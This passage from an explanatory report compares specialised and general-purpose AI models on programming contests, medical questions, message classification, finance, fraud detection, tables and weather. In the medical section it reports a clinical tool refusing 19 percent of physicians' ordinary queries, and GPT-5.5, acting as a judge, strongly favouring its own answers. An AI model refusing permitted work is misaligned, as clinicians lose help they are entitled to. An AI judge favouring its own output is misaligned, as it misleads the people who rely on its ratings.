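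The extra training also helped with ordinary software work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in software projects, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. A procedure for splitting olympiad problems into subtasks does not help with fixing these faults. Programming skill is useful for many tasks, including finding and exploiting security holes.

### *The Bitter Lesson*

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described this pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes the program. Sutton's examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

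The step from o1-ioi to o3 fits this account quite well. o1-ioi already relied on large-scale computing as well as human design, since it wrote 10,000 programs per subtask. People had designed how it divided up the problems and chose among the answers, and in o3 more training replaced that part.

Sutton was writing about the long run, though, and did not say when hand-built methods would stop being useful. One such method still helped a team without access to the strongest models a year after o1-ioi. Samadi and colleagues adapted o1-ioi's clustering for gpt-oss-120b and added a tournament in which the model compared programs from different clusters two at a time. Without further training, this procedure raised the score on the 2025 problems from 300 to 446.75, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

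### General-purpose entries in 2025

OpenAI itself had dropped most of the machinery by then. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that the company trained no special model for the 2025 olympiad. It entered several general-purpose reasoning models, the best of which had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another model and a simple rule of thumb chose among their programs. The system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that within a year the model alone might do better than any surrounding code the team could write.

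The finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) took place a few weeks later. In the ICPC, university teams of three share one computer for five hours. There are no subtasks, so a program must pass every hidden test to count. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said the company had not trained any model for the contest or built special code around the models it used. GPT-5 solved 11 problems. An experimental model solved the remaining one on its ninth submission and also chose which programs to submit. The models could run their code but had no internet access.

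Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, which would have placed it second among the teams. One of them, which no university team solved, was about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts as quickly as possible. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) explains that several copies of the model proposed solutions, ran tests, and then improved their programs based on all the attempts. The organisers confirmed Google's solutions but did not examine the system that produced them.

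A general-purpose model can do many jobs and still have been trained heavily for programming contests. Lin and Cheng say that Google trained Gemini on some of the hardest programming problems available. By 2025 the leading companies no longer needed a separate model for each contest, but they still trained their models for this kind of problem.

### NVIDIA's specialised system

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised system that NVIDIA built for the August 2026 informatics olympiad. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) also gives Xu's score.

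The NVIDIA team started from two general models: Nemotron-3 Nano, which uses about 3 billion weights for each token, and Nemotron-3 Ultra, which uses 55 billion. They collected 22,000 contest problems and had another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write solutions with full working. They then fine-tuned both Nemotron models on that material. They also trained Nano with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a program that earned full marks and 0 for anything else.

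The last component, GenCorrect, works in up to five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system submits ten that differ as much as possible. The model then sees the scores on each subtask, along with some of the earlier programs, and tries again. The team developed all this on the 2025 problems, where the stages added up as follows:

| Stage | Nano, points out of 600 | Ultra, points out of 600 |
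|---|---|---|
| General model, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After fine-tuning on worked solutions | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | (not done) |
| With GenCorrect, 50 submissions per problem | 468 | 502 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the score of the weak model, Nano, and added only 31 points to that of the strong one, Ultra. The contrast was even greater on LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of contest problems, where Nano went from solving 17.6 percent of the problems to 71.6 percent after both kinds of training, while Ultra went from 72.6 to 74.5 percent. Ultra had already learned most of what the worked solutions could teach. Some of the difference, however, comes from the amount of training, since Nano was trained on 1.2 million solutions in three passes and Ultra on about 478,000 in one.

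GenCorrect had the opposite pattern. Nano gained 108 points between the first and fifth rounds and Ultra gained 158, so the stronger model benefited more from the feedback. Ficek and colleagues do not report GenCorrect scores for either model without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of Ultra's 502 points depended on it.

For the live contest, the team replaced DeepSeek's solutions with ones written by GLM-5.2, another general-purpose model. This raised Ultra's single-program score on the 2025 problems from 304 to about 356. The contest specialist still scored lower than GLM-5.2, the general model it had learned from, which scored about 396 on the same test without any help from NVIDIA. Much of the apparent specialisation here is ability copied from one general model into another.

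The team made two other changes for the contest. They stored Ultra's weights at lower precision, which lowered the score per program but let it write programs 3.7 times as fast. They also enlarged the final round to 1,000 candidates, ranked partly by running them on generated tests, as o1-ioi's had been. These contest-specific changes may have made little difference. When the team later ran its standard five-round procedure on the 2026 problems five times, the scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, a range that includes the live score.

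NVIDIA's run was unofficial, and nobody from the olympiad supervised it. The team followed the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but used as many as 760 high-end processors at once. The result is therefore weak evidence of how efficiently the system solves problems compared with a human contestant.

### Full marks without a contest system

General models were close behind, if they were behind at all. In July 2026 an OpenAI system entered the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, which bring together 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small amount of surrounding code. It solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the human finalists could solve, according to Understanding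 AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

By October 29, two general models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, had full marks on olympiad problems from three years, according to the leaderboard in Vals AI's *IOI* (2026). They worked inside OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that lets a model write files and run programs. They had no internet access and got no scores while they worked, so each had to decide when a program was finished. NVIDIA's system, by contrast, had 50 scored submissions per problem. Vals AI ran its tests after the contests, but the 2026 problems came out only after the models' training, and Gemini 4 Argon got full marks on those too. Its average cost was $5.31 a problem.

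Brown's prediction was roughly right, if a little early. Through general training, models learned to do what the hand-built selection procedure of 2024 had done. In 2026 a company gained from specialising again, starting from a base model that was better than before but still not the best available. How long such a lead lasts probably depends on how easily developers can check answers. They can mark millions of contest programs automatically, which helps with both general training and hand-built selection, but the makers of specialised clinical products have no automatic way to check answers to most of the questions doctors ask.

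## Medical questions

Computers can mark the multiple-choice answers on medical licensing exams, so researchers used these exams for the early comparisons between medical and general-purpose models. By the end of 2023, a general model had the top score. But doctors rarely ask multiple-choice questions at work. In June 2026, two studies based on real questions from doctors reached opposite conclusions about whether a tool built for medicine answers them better than a general chatbot.

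### Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2

The best-known exam benchmark is MedQA, which has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general language model that the company had fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5 percent. GPT-4, which had no special medical training, scored 81.4 percent with five sample questions in its prompt. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2 percent without changing its weights. Their method, Medprompt, works as follows:

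1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a separate training set. The program keeps the questions GPT-4 got right, along with the reasoning, and discards the rest.
2. Another model turns each question into a vector. For a new exam question, the program finds the five stored questions with the closest vectors and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

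The program measures how far apart two questions with vectors v and w are by

distance = 1 − (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A question about chest pain in a runner therefore brings up other questions about similar complaints. Shuffling the options helps because GPT-4 slightly favoured some positions in the list. If it picks option B merely because it comes second, its votes will scatter once the options move.

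Written reasoning added the most, 3.4 percentage points, while the sample questions and the shuffled vote added 2.2 each. These figures depend somewhat on the order in which the team added the parts. GPT-4 also scored higher with examples of its own reasoning than with the reasoning clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 (86.9 percent against 83.8). To check that they had not tuned the method to the test, Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end. Medprompt did slightly better on those questions than on the rest.

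Nothing in the procedure is specific to medicine, and it improved GPT-4's scores about as much on exams in subjects such as law and accounting. The procedure still needed a set of medical practice questions, though. The comparison does not isolate the effect of medical training, because GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 started from different base models. It does show how much prompting matters, since a better prompt raised GPT-4's score by almost nine points, more than the five by which it had trailed Med-PaLM 2.

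As in the programming contests, newer models soon made the extra techniques less useful. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0 percent on MedQA with a plain prompt, and that adding five sample questions lowered its score. With so few errors left, the exam was now of little use for telling which model was better.

### What the clinical tools are

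In 2026, doctors use specialised products built on language models, including OpenEvidence, which is free to verified US clinicians and carries advertising, and UpToDate Expert AI, which costs an individual about $699 a year. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, describe OpenEvidence as a retrieval-augmented tool, meaning that it searches for relevant sources and gives them to a language model to answer from. They examined 4,979 of its references and could not confirm that any was made up, but they did not test whether the references supported its answers.

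The companies have not disclosed how their systems work, including which models they use and how much medical training those models received. As far as outsiders can tell, the comparison is between a general-purpose model used directly and a specialised system built on one. A clinical tool could therefore do worse because its medical additions do not help, or because its underlying model is older or weaker. The general-purpose models in both 2026 studies could search the web too, which made the two kinds of system more alike.

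### General models ahead

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) first reported that general models were ahead. *Nature Medicine* published a much revised version in June 2026, with newer models and a new test. It also released a *Peer Review File* with the reviewers' objections and the team's replies.

The revised study compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with the two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. On 500 MedQA questions, Gemini got 97.4 percent right, OpenEvidence 89.6 and UpToDate 88.4, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The team also used 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, for which physicians wrote marking criteria. GPT scored 88.0 percent on these prompts,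 Gemini 79.3, Claude 77.0, OpenEvidence 62.6 and UpToDate 61.3.

For the new test, the researchers took 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, typed into its private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians graded the answers without knowing which system produced them. Three physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Among the general models, Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. The clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, averaged 3.24 and 3.17, both slightly below the free AI summaries in Google Search (3.27). All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

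UpToDate refused to answer 19 percent of the queries, while the three general models and OpenEvidence refused 1 to 3 percent. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful advice or made things up. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The graders' comments on low-scoring answers make this doubtful. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, but it also received 12 of the 33 about missing safety information, compared with 2 to 4 for each general model. These counts are only suggestive, because comments were optional and the team sorted them into categories afterwards.

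### The objections

The original study had no human graders. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers, so OpenAI had made the test, the grader and the top-scoring model. After a reviewer objected, the team replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of the same three general models it was testing. The reviewer replied that some circularity remained and that the physicians' grades should be the main evidence, and the team agreed.

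MedQA and HealthBench are also public, so their questions may have been in the general models' training data. This objection does not apply to the hospital queries, which had never been public. Another reviewer asked whether HealthBench's standard of good communication was fair to tools for health professionals, since some of its conversations are with patients. In the hospital test, the physicians judged how clear the answers were for clinicians, and OpenEvidence still came last.

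The team could not fully answer the complaint about unequal access. It queried the general models through their programming interfaces, but had to type questions by hand into the clinical tools' websites, where hidden instructions or length limits may have affected the answers. It also collected the clinical tools' exam and HealthBench answers in autumn 2025, several months before it collected the general models' answers. For the hospital queries, it tested all the systems in February 2026.

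The companies also objected. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of having an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, then published the study after it declined. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required. UpToDate complained that outsiders could not reproduce the results. This is a fair criticism of the hospital test, because the researchers published only a sample of the queries.

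### OpenEvidence ahead

Later that June, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. It used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence in one week, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass. A language model lightly reworded the questions to protect privacy.

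A group of 149 US physicians graded answers to questions from their own specialties. For each question, a physician saw two unlabelled answers side by side and said which was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness. The physicians made 1,156 comparisons. The main analysis used ratings from the 100 physicians who saw the answers without citations, because citations could reveal which system had written an answer.

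The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 35 has a win difference of +25 percentage points. This does not mean that 25 percent more of its answers are correct, since a grader may prefer one of two correct answers. For accuracy, the results were:

| System | Main analysis | Counting only "much better" as a win | HealthBench questions |
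|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +9.6 | +14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | +2.8 | −9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +0.2 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −12.6 | −8.0 |

OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures. Its largest lead in the main analysis was on source quality (+38.8), although the physicians in that analysis could not see the citations. They may have been responding to guidelines mentioned in the text, or just to an authoritative style. The median comparison took about two minutes, so most graders probably relied on what they already knew instead of looking things up.

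Answer length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result. Physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83 percent of its comparisons. Length explains less of OpenEvidence's lead, because OpenEvidence had an accuracy win difference of +17.2 even when its answer was shorter.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
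|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | 100 queries to a hospital's private GPT | 620 queries to OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians, not matched to topics | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method of grading | Scored each answer from 1 to 4 | Chose between two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | By hand, through its website | Through its programming interface |
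| Prompting of general models | Web search on, no attempt to match answer length or format | Web search on, little medical prompting |

OpenEvidence, which came out ahead in the study, helped plan the data collection. It also ran the survey, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2 percent of the people it contacted finished. However, none of the authors works for the company. They fixed the analysis in advance, and the statistician carried it out without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can have the answers graded again. OpenEvidence's accuracy lead was +33.8 among physicians with an account and +22.6 among those without one, so familiarity with the product may have added to the lead but cannot account for most of it.

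The source of the questions is a bigger concern than the survey, because each kind of system won on questions from its own users. OpenEvidence has tuned its product for its users, who probably ask it the kinds of questions it answers well. A doctor who takes difficult cases to ChatGPT instead would not have contributed those cases to the sample. The hospital queries have the opposite bias, because they came from clinicians who had chosen to ask GPT.

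The source of the questions cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the studies' results also conflict on HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored far below the general models in one study and beat them in the other. The difference could come from the grading, since one team had AI models apply written criteria and the other asked physicians to choose between answers. Feng and colleagues also had the general models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the three AI judges' combined ranking had almost no correlation with the physicians' ranking (−0.067). But the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, so using AI graders would not alone have made OpenEvidence lose.

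OpenEvidence may also have improved between the two studies. The NYU study used HealthBench answers from September 2025, and the later study used answers from June 2026. Newer general models are less likely to explain the different results, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies. It came first on the hospital queries but lost to OpenEvidence four months later.

Neither study shows how well the general models could do with careful prompting. Feng and colleagues say they compared the systems as a clinician would ordinarily use them, and acknowledge that tailored prompts might improve the general models' results. The improvement could be substantial, given how much Medprompt improved GPT-4's results.

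The most plausible explanation is that OpenEvidence is better for the quick reference questions its users ask, while general models do better on the broader mix of questions clinicians bring to a chatbot. Some doctors already divide their questions this way. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for something like a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Neither study measured whether the answers improved patient outcomes.

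A third comparison, from later in 2026, also found that the ranking depends on the task. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on Chinese-language material. Each system answered at least 311 of 319 guideline questions correctly. OpenEvidence came seventh on short cases that stated the clinical question. It came first on real laboratory reports, where the system had to work out the problem itself, but with only 45 percent of the available points. A Chinese medical system, Baichuan-M4, had the best overall score, and OpenEvidence was second, barely ahead of the general model Kimi-K3. The laboratory result does not fit the idea that OpenEvidence is good only for looking things up.

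### Fine-tuning on medical text

A company can also specialise the model itself by training it further on medical material. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested this on medical vocabulary, where such training ought to help. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with 8 billion weights, with UltraMedical, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. The two tasks were to pick the right definition of a term from five options and to classify whether a word in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand.

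The general model scored higher than the medical model at both choosing definitions and spotting jargon. It chose the right definition 76.1 percent of the time, against 74.1 percent for the medical model, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On spotting jargon it scored 58.8 percent against 53.1, where guessing would give 50. The medical model tended to label any word in a clinical record as jargon, including "tablet" and "addiction". Ordinary words mislabelled as jargon made up 367 of the 368 items that only the medical model got wrong. The medical model was also overconfident, which would make its errors harder for a user to notice.

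Keng and Sun then looked at which parts of the two networks contributed to the answers. Mostly the same parts mattered in both, but the medical model gave more weight to a few that favoured the answer "jargon". Reducing that weight raised its score on the task from 53.1 to 56.1 percent. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model too likely to answer "jargon", without adding much knowledge of specialist language.

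This result comes from a single pair of small models, and the researchers could not separate the effect of medical text from other features of the fine-tuning. Medical training can work much better than this. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a medically tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images and lost only a little general ability. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma's 27-billion-weight version often ranked second, while the other medical models did no better than several general ones. A model's medical label is therefore weak evidence that it will answer medical questions better. We can infer little about OpenEvidence from the jargon result, because its advantage, if it has one, may come more from its search and choice of sources than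 from its weights.

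## Where specialised models remain

The medical studies compared the quality of different systems' answers. But for many everyday jobs, several kinds of model are accurate enough, so a company can choose mainly on cost. Specialised models have lasted best where the job depends on data that was scarce in the training of chatbot models, such as card payments or wind speeds.

### The cost of sorting messages

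Suppose a company wants to automatically send each customer message to the right team, such as billing or deliveries. It can train its own classifier, as Wulczyn and colleagues did for abusive comments, or prompt a general model.

The classifier has a fixed yearly cost F, which pays for labelling, engineers and retraining, and a small running cost s for each message. The general model has almost no fixed cost, but its provider charges g per message. For N messages a year, the classifier costs F + sN and the general model costs gN. The two cost the same at

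break-even volume = F / (g − s)

and the classifier is cheaper above that volume.

Suppose F is $60,000, s is $0.00001 and g is $0.0004. The break-even volume is about 154 million messages a year, or roughly 420,000 a day, which few companies receive. A company with 20 million messages a year would pay $60,200 for the classifier and $8,000 for the general model. If g fell tenfold, to $0.00004, the break-even volume would rise to 2 billion. If g fell to s, the classifier would never pay for itself.

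These figures are invented, but the value of g is realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page lists $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for the company's cheapest GPT-5.6 model. If the instructions and the message together take 1,400 tokens and the answer takes 100, the cost is $0.0004. The table uses the same token counts, F and s for other low-priced models. The Gemini prices come from Google's price list and the Claude price from Willison.

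| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per message | Break-even volume per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before July 30, 2026 | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.0020 | 30 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, since then | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.0004 | 154 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | $0.0005 | 122 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $0.0007 | 91 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $0.0019 | 32 million |

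The first row follows from an 80 percent price cut. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announces the cut and names classifying customer interactions as a job that can now become economical at scale. This single cut made the break-even volume five times as high.

How a company writes its prompt affects the cost almost as much as its choice of model. OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual input price for text it has recently processed and stored. If 1,200 of the 1,400 input tokens are instructions that stay the same, and the model answers with a five-token label, a message costs about $0.00007 and the break-even volume is about a billion. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning first, the cost rises to about $0.00067 and the break-even volume falls to about 91 million. Google halves its prices for work submitted in batches, which would suit a company that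 can sort its messages overnight.

### How quickly prices fall

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, which is also the value of g in the example.

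At that rate, a tenfold fall in g would take about 11 months. It would probably take longer for sorting messages, because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, and language models have been able to sort messages for several years. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the tenfold fall would take about 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate than Epoch AI's, of between five- and tenfold a year.

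Both estimates concern the cost of a fixed level of performance, which can fall while list prices stay the same. GPT-5.6 Luna costs almost exactly as much per token as GPT-5.4 nano, an earlier-generation model in the same price tier. A customer with a hard task gets better performance for the same money, but a customer whose messages the older model already sorted correctly saves nothing until a provider offers a cheaper model. Prices can also rise. Google's price list shows the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash doubling on January 1, 2027.

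Competition has helped customers so far. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. Part of the fall in prices may be temporary. In a comment on Epoch AI's article, Nils Lehr points out that AI companies have been making large losses, so investors may be paying for some of the discount.

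### What the formula leaves out

The break-even formula applies only if both systems make the same number of mistakes, and a small difference in accuracy can matter more than the price. Suppose each wrongly sorted message costs 10 cents of someone's time. If the classifier is right one percentage point more often, the general model's extra errors add $0.001 to the average cost per message, more than twice what the provider charges, and the break-even volume falls from 154 million to 43 million messages. If the general model is one point more accurate instead, the classifier never pays for itself.

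It also leaves out risk. A company has to spend most of F before it knows whether its classifier will be useful, whereas a member of staff can try a prompt on a few hundred old messages in an afternoon. Many ideas for automating office work turn out badly, so being able to abandon one cheaply is valuable. The general model is also easier to maintain, since staff can add a category for a new product by editing the prompt, as with moderation rules.

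A general model is even more attractive to a company with many small jobs. Ten separate classifiers, each handling 20 million items a year, would cost about $602,000 in total. One general model would do all ten jobs for $80,000, under a single contract and a single security review. But the company would depend on one provider, whose price rises and decisions to retire old models would affect all ten jobs.

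General models have also made classifiers cheaper to build, since they can label the training examples and write much of the code. A company can start by prompting a general model, collect its answers, have staff correct a sample, and train a small classifier on the result if the volume ever justifies it. F is therefore probably falling as well, although the formula treats it as fixed.

### BloombergGPT

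Some companies have gone much further than training a classifier. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced a language model with 50 billion weights, which it had pretrained from scratch. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) explain that most of Bloomberg's uses for language models were financial, and that they expected a general model to be weaker on these. They also wanted to keep a general model's abilities, so they mixed 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text.

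The main argument for the project was the archive of financial documents Bloomberg had collected over decades. But most of the financial text, 298 billion tokens, came from websites with financial content. Company filings made up 2 percent of the whole training set, and writing by Bloomberg's journalists and analysts made up less than 1 percent. A general model's web training data could have included much of the same material.

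*FinGPT* (2023) estimates that the training run took 650,000 hours of processor time and cost about $2.67 million. The estimate excludes the team's salaries and the cost of repeating the run when the model's knowledge of markets goes out of date.

The money paid for a model that, according to Wu and colleagues, beat existing models by wide margins on financial tasks and matched them on general ones. It could also turn ordinary sentences into Bloomberg's own query language. However, OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores with those Bloomberg had published and with those of models that other researchers had trained for each task. The last row shows the percentage of correct answers, and the others show F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

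| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging sentiment about one aspect of a text | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about company figures | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on everything except finding names. Financial pretraining may not explain that exception, because GPT-NeoX, an older general model with 20 billion weights, matched BloombergGPT's score of 61. Financial text may still have helped BloombergGPT, since GPT-4 was probably much larger, but a company could get better results by renting a general model than by spending millions to build its own.

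The small task-specific models were cheap and did much better than BloombergGPT, but they sometimes did very poorly on unfamiliar data. A fine-tuned BERT beat GPT-4 by nine points on headlines, and a conditional random field, a statistical method from before deep learning, beat GPT-4 by 26 points at finding names. But the conditional random field scored 83 only after training on agreements similar to those in the test. When trained on general text instead, it scored 17, while GPT-4 scored 36 even without examples in its prompt.

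### Expertise that stays inside a company

By 2026, companies that wanted a financial or legal model usually fine-tuned an existing one. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) describe two recent attempts in *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟* ("Do smaller AI models threaten the big technology companies?"), a *Financial Times* column that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic.

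Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, had the low-cost Chinese model Kimi 2.6 work through a set of legal tasks. Harvey and the company Fireworks AI then trained the model on only its correct answers. The model's performance improved by almost 40 percent, which put it level with the leading general models at an eleventh of the cost. Days before the results came out, Anthropic released a new Opus model that did better on the same tests.

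Bridgewater, an investment firm, used knowledge that is harder for a general model to acquire. Its experts first wrote detailed prompts, but accuracy stalled below 80 percent, apparently because they could not put everything they knew into words. The firm then worked with the AI company Thinking Machines to fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model on how its investors actually solved problems. The fine-tuned model reached 85 percent accuracy and made about 30 percent fewer errors than the leading general models, at a fourteenth of the cost.

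The new Opus model ended Harvey's lead in quality but not its cost saving. Bridgewater's lead may last longer because the judgments it trained on are private. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor note that AI companies are hiring experts to supply this kind of knowledge, so Bridgewater's advantage depends on how much of its method outsiders can reproduce.

### Card fraud and recommendations

Payment companies have private data on a much larger scale. A fraud detector takes the record of a card payment, with details such as the amount, time, merchant, card type and device, and has to score it in a fraction of a second while the customer waits. The public text used to train a general model contains very few payment records and doesn't show how a particular card or merchant usually behaves. Cost is a smaller problem, because checking a billion payments with a general model at $0.0004 each would cost $400,000,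 which a large payment company could afford.

Stripe, which processes online payments, used to train separate models to detect fraud, predict disputes and help banks approve genuine payments. In May 2025 it announced a single model pretrained on tens of billions of transactions. The model turns each payment into a vector, much as a language model does with words. Smaller models then use these vectors for particular jobs.

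One job is to spot card testing, in which criminals make many small payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Each payment may look harmless on its own, so Stripe feeds a sequence of vectors representing payments into a classifier, which checks the pattern for signs of an attack. The company said this raised the share of attacks on its largest customers that it detected from 59 to 97 percent. Payment records are confidential, so there is no public benchmark for fraud detection, and outsiders cannot check this figure or say which company's system is best in 2026.

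Netflix described a similar change in March 2025. It had been running many specialised recommendation models, such as one for the "Continue Watching" row and another for a member's top picks. Each learned separately from much the same viewing histories, and an improvement to one was hard to transfer to the rest. Netflix then pretrained one large model on hundreds of billions of member interactions, such as playing a particular film on a television for 40 minutes. The model learns to predict what a member will do next from the sequence of earlier interactions. Other Netflix systems use the vectors it produces or a fine-tuned version of the model.

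A film that nobody has watched yet doesn't appear in viewing histories, so the recommendation model also uses descriptive information such as genre and storyline. A language model could help here because it was trained on text about films and actors, but it has no record of what 300 million households watched last night.

Stripe and Netflix kept their own models, but these are no longer as narrow as a fraud detector from 2011. Within its own business, each company has moved from task-specific models to more general ones, as happened in language processing.

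### Tables

Much business data is in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each measurement. For about a decade, the standard way to predict a missing column, such as whether a customer will leave, was *gradient boosting*. This method builds a series of small decision trees, each of which asks a few yes-or-no questions about a row. Each new tree learns to correct the errors left by the earlier ones:

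new prediction = old prediction + η × (output of the new tree)

where η is a small number, often about 0.1, that stops any one tree from having too much influence. A boosted model trains in minutes on an ordinary computer, but it is narrow. A model that predicts which customers will leave a phone company cannot be used on hospital records.

In January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that competes with boosting, in *Nature*. They trained it to predict hidden values in more than 100 million artificial tables, which they generated using random rules linking the columns. To use TabPFN, someone gives it a table of labelled rows along with the new rows, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass without changing its weights. The labelled rows serve the same purpose as the written examples in a few-shot prompt.

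On tables with up to 10,000 rows, Hollmann and colleagues found that the pretrained model TabPFN produced better classifications in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the best older methods did after four hours of tuning. A November 2025 version accepts up to 50,000 rows. In TabArena, a public comparison that began in 2025, pretrained models also did best on small datasets, while boosted trees remained strong competitors overall. These results give a hospital with records of 2,000 patients good reason to try TabPFN, and a phone company with ten million customers good reason to keep using trees.

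TabPFN is a broad model for tables, but it cannot hold a conversation. Its training included no real tables, so it can apply what it learned about how columns tend to be related to a new problem, but not knowledge of customers or diseases.

### Weather and protein structure

Weather models take in measurements such as temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at many heights, on a grid that covers the Earth. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, and repeats this until it has a ten-day forecast. Its training data covers about four decades of past weather, reconstructed from observations.

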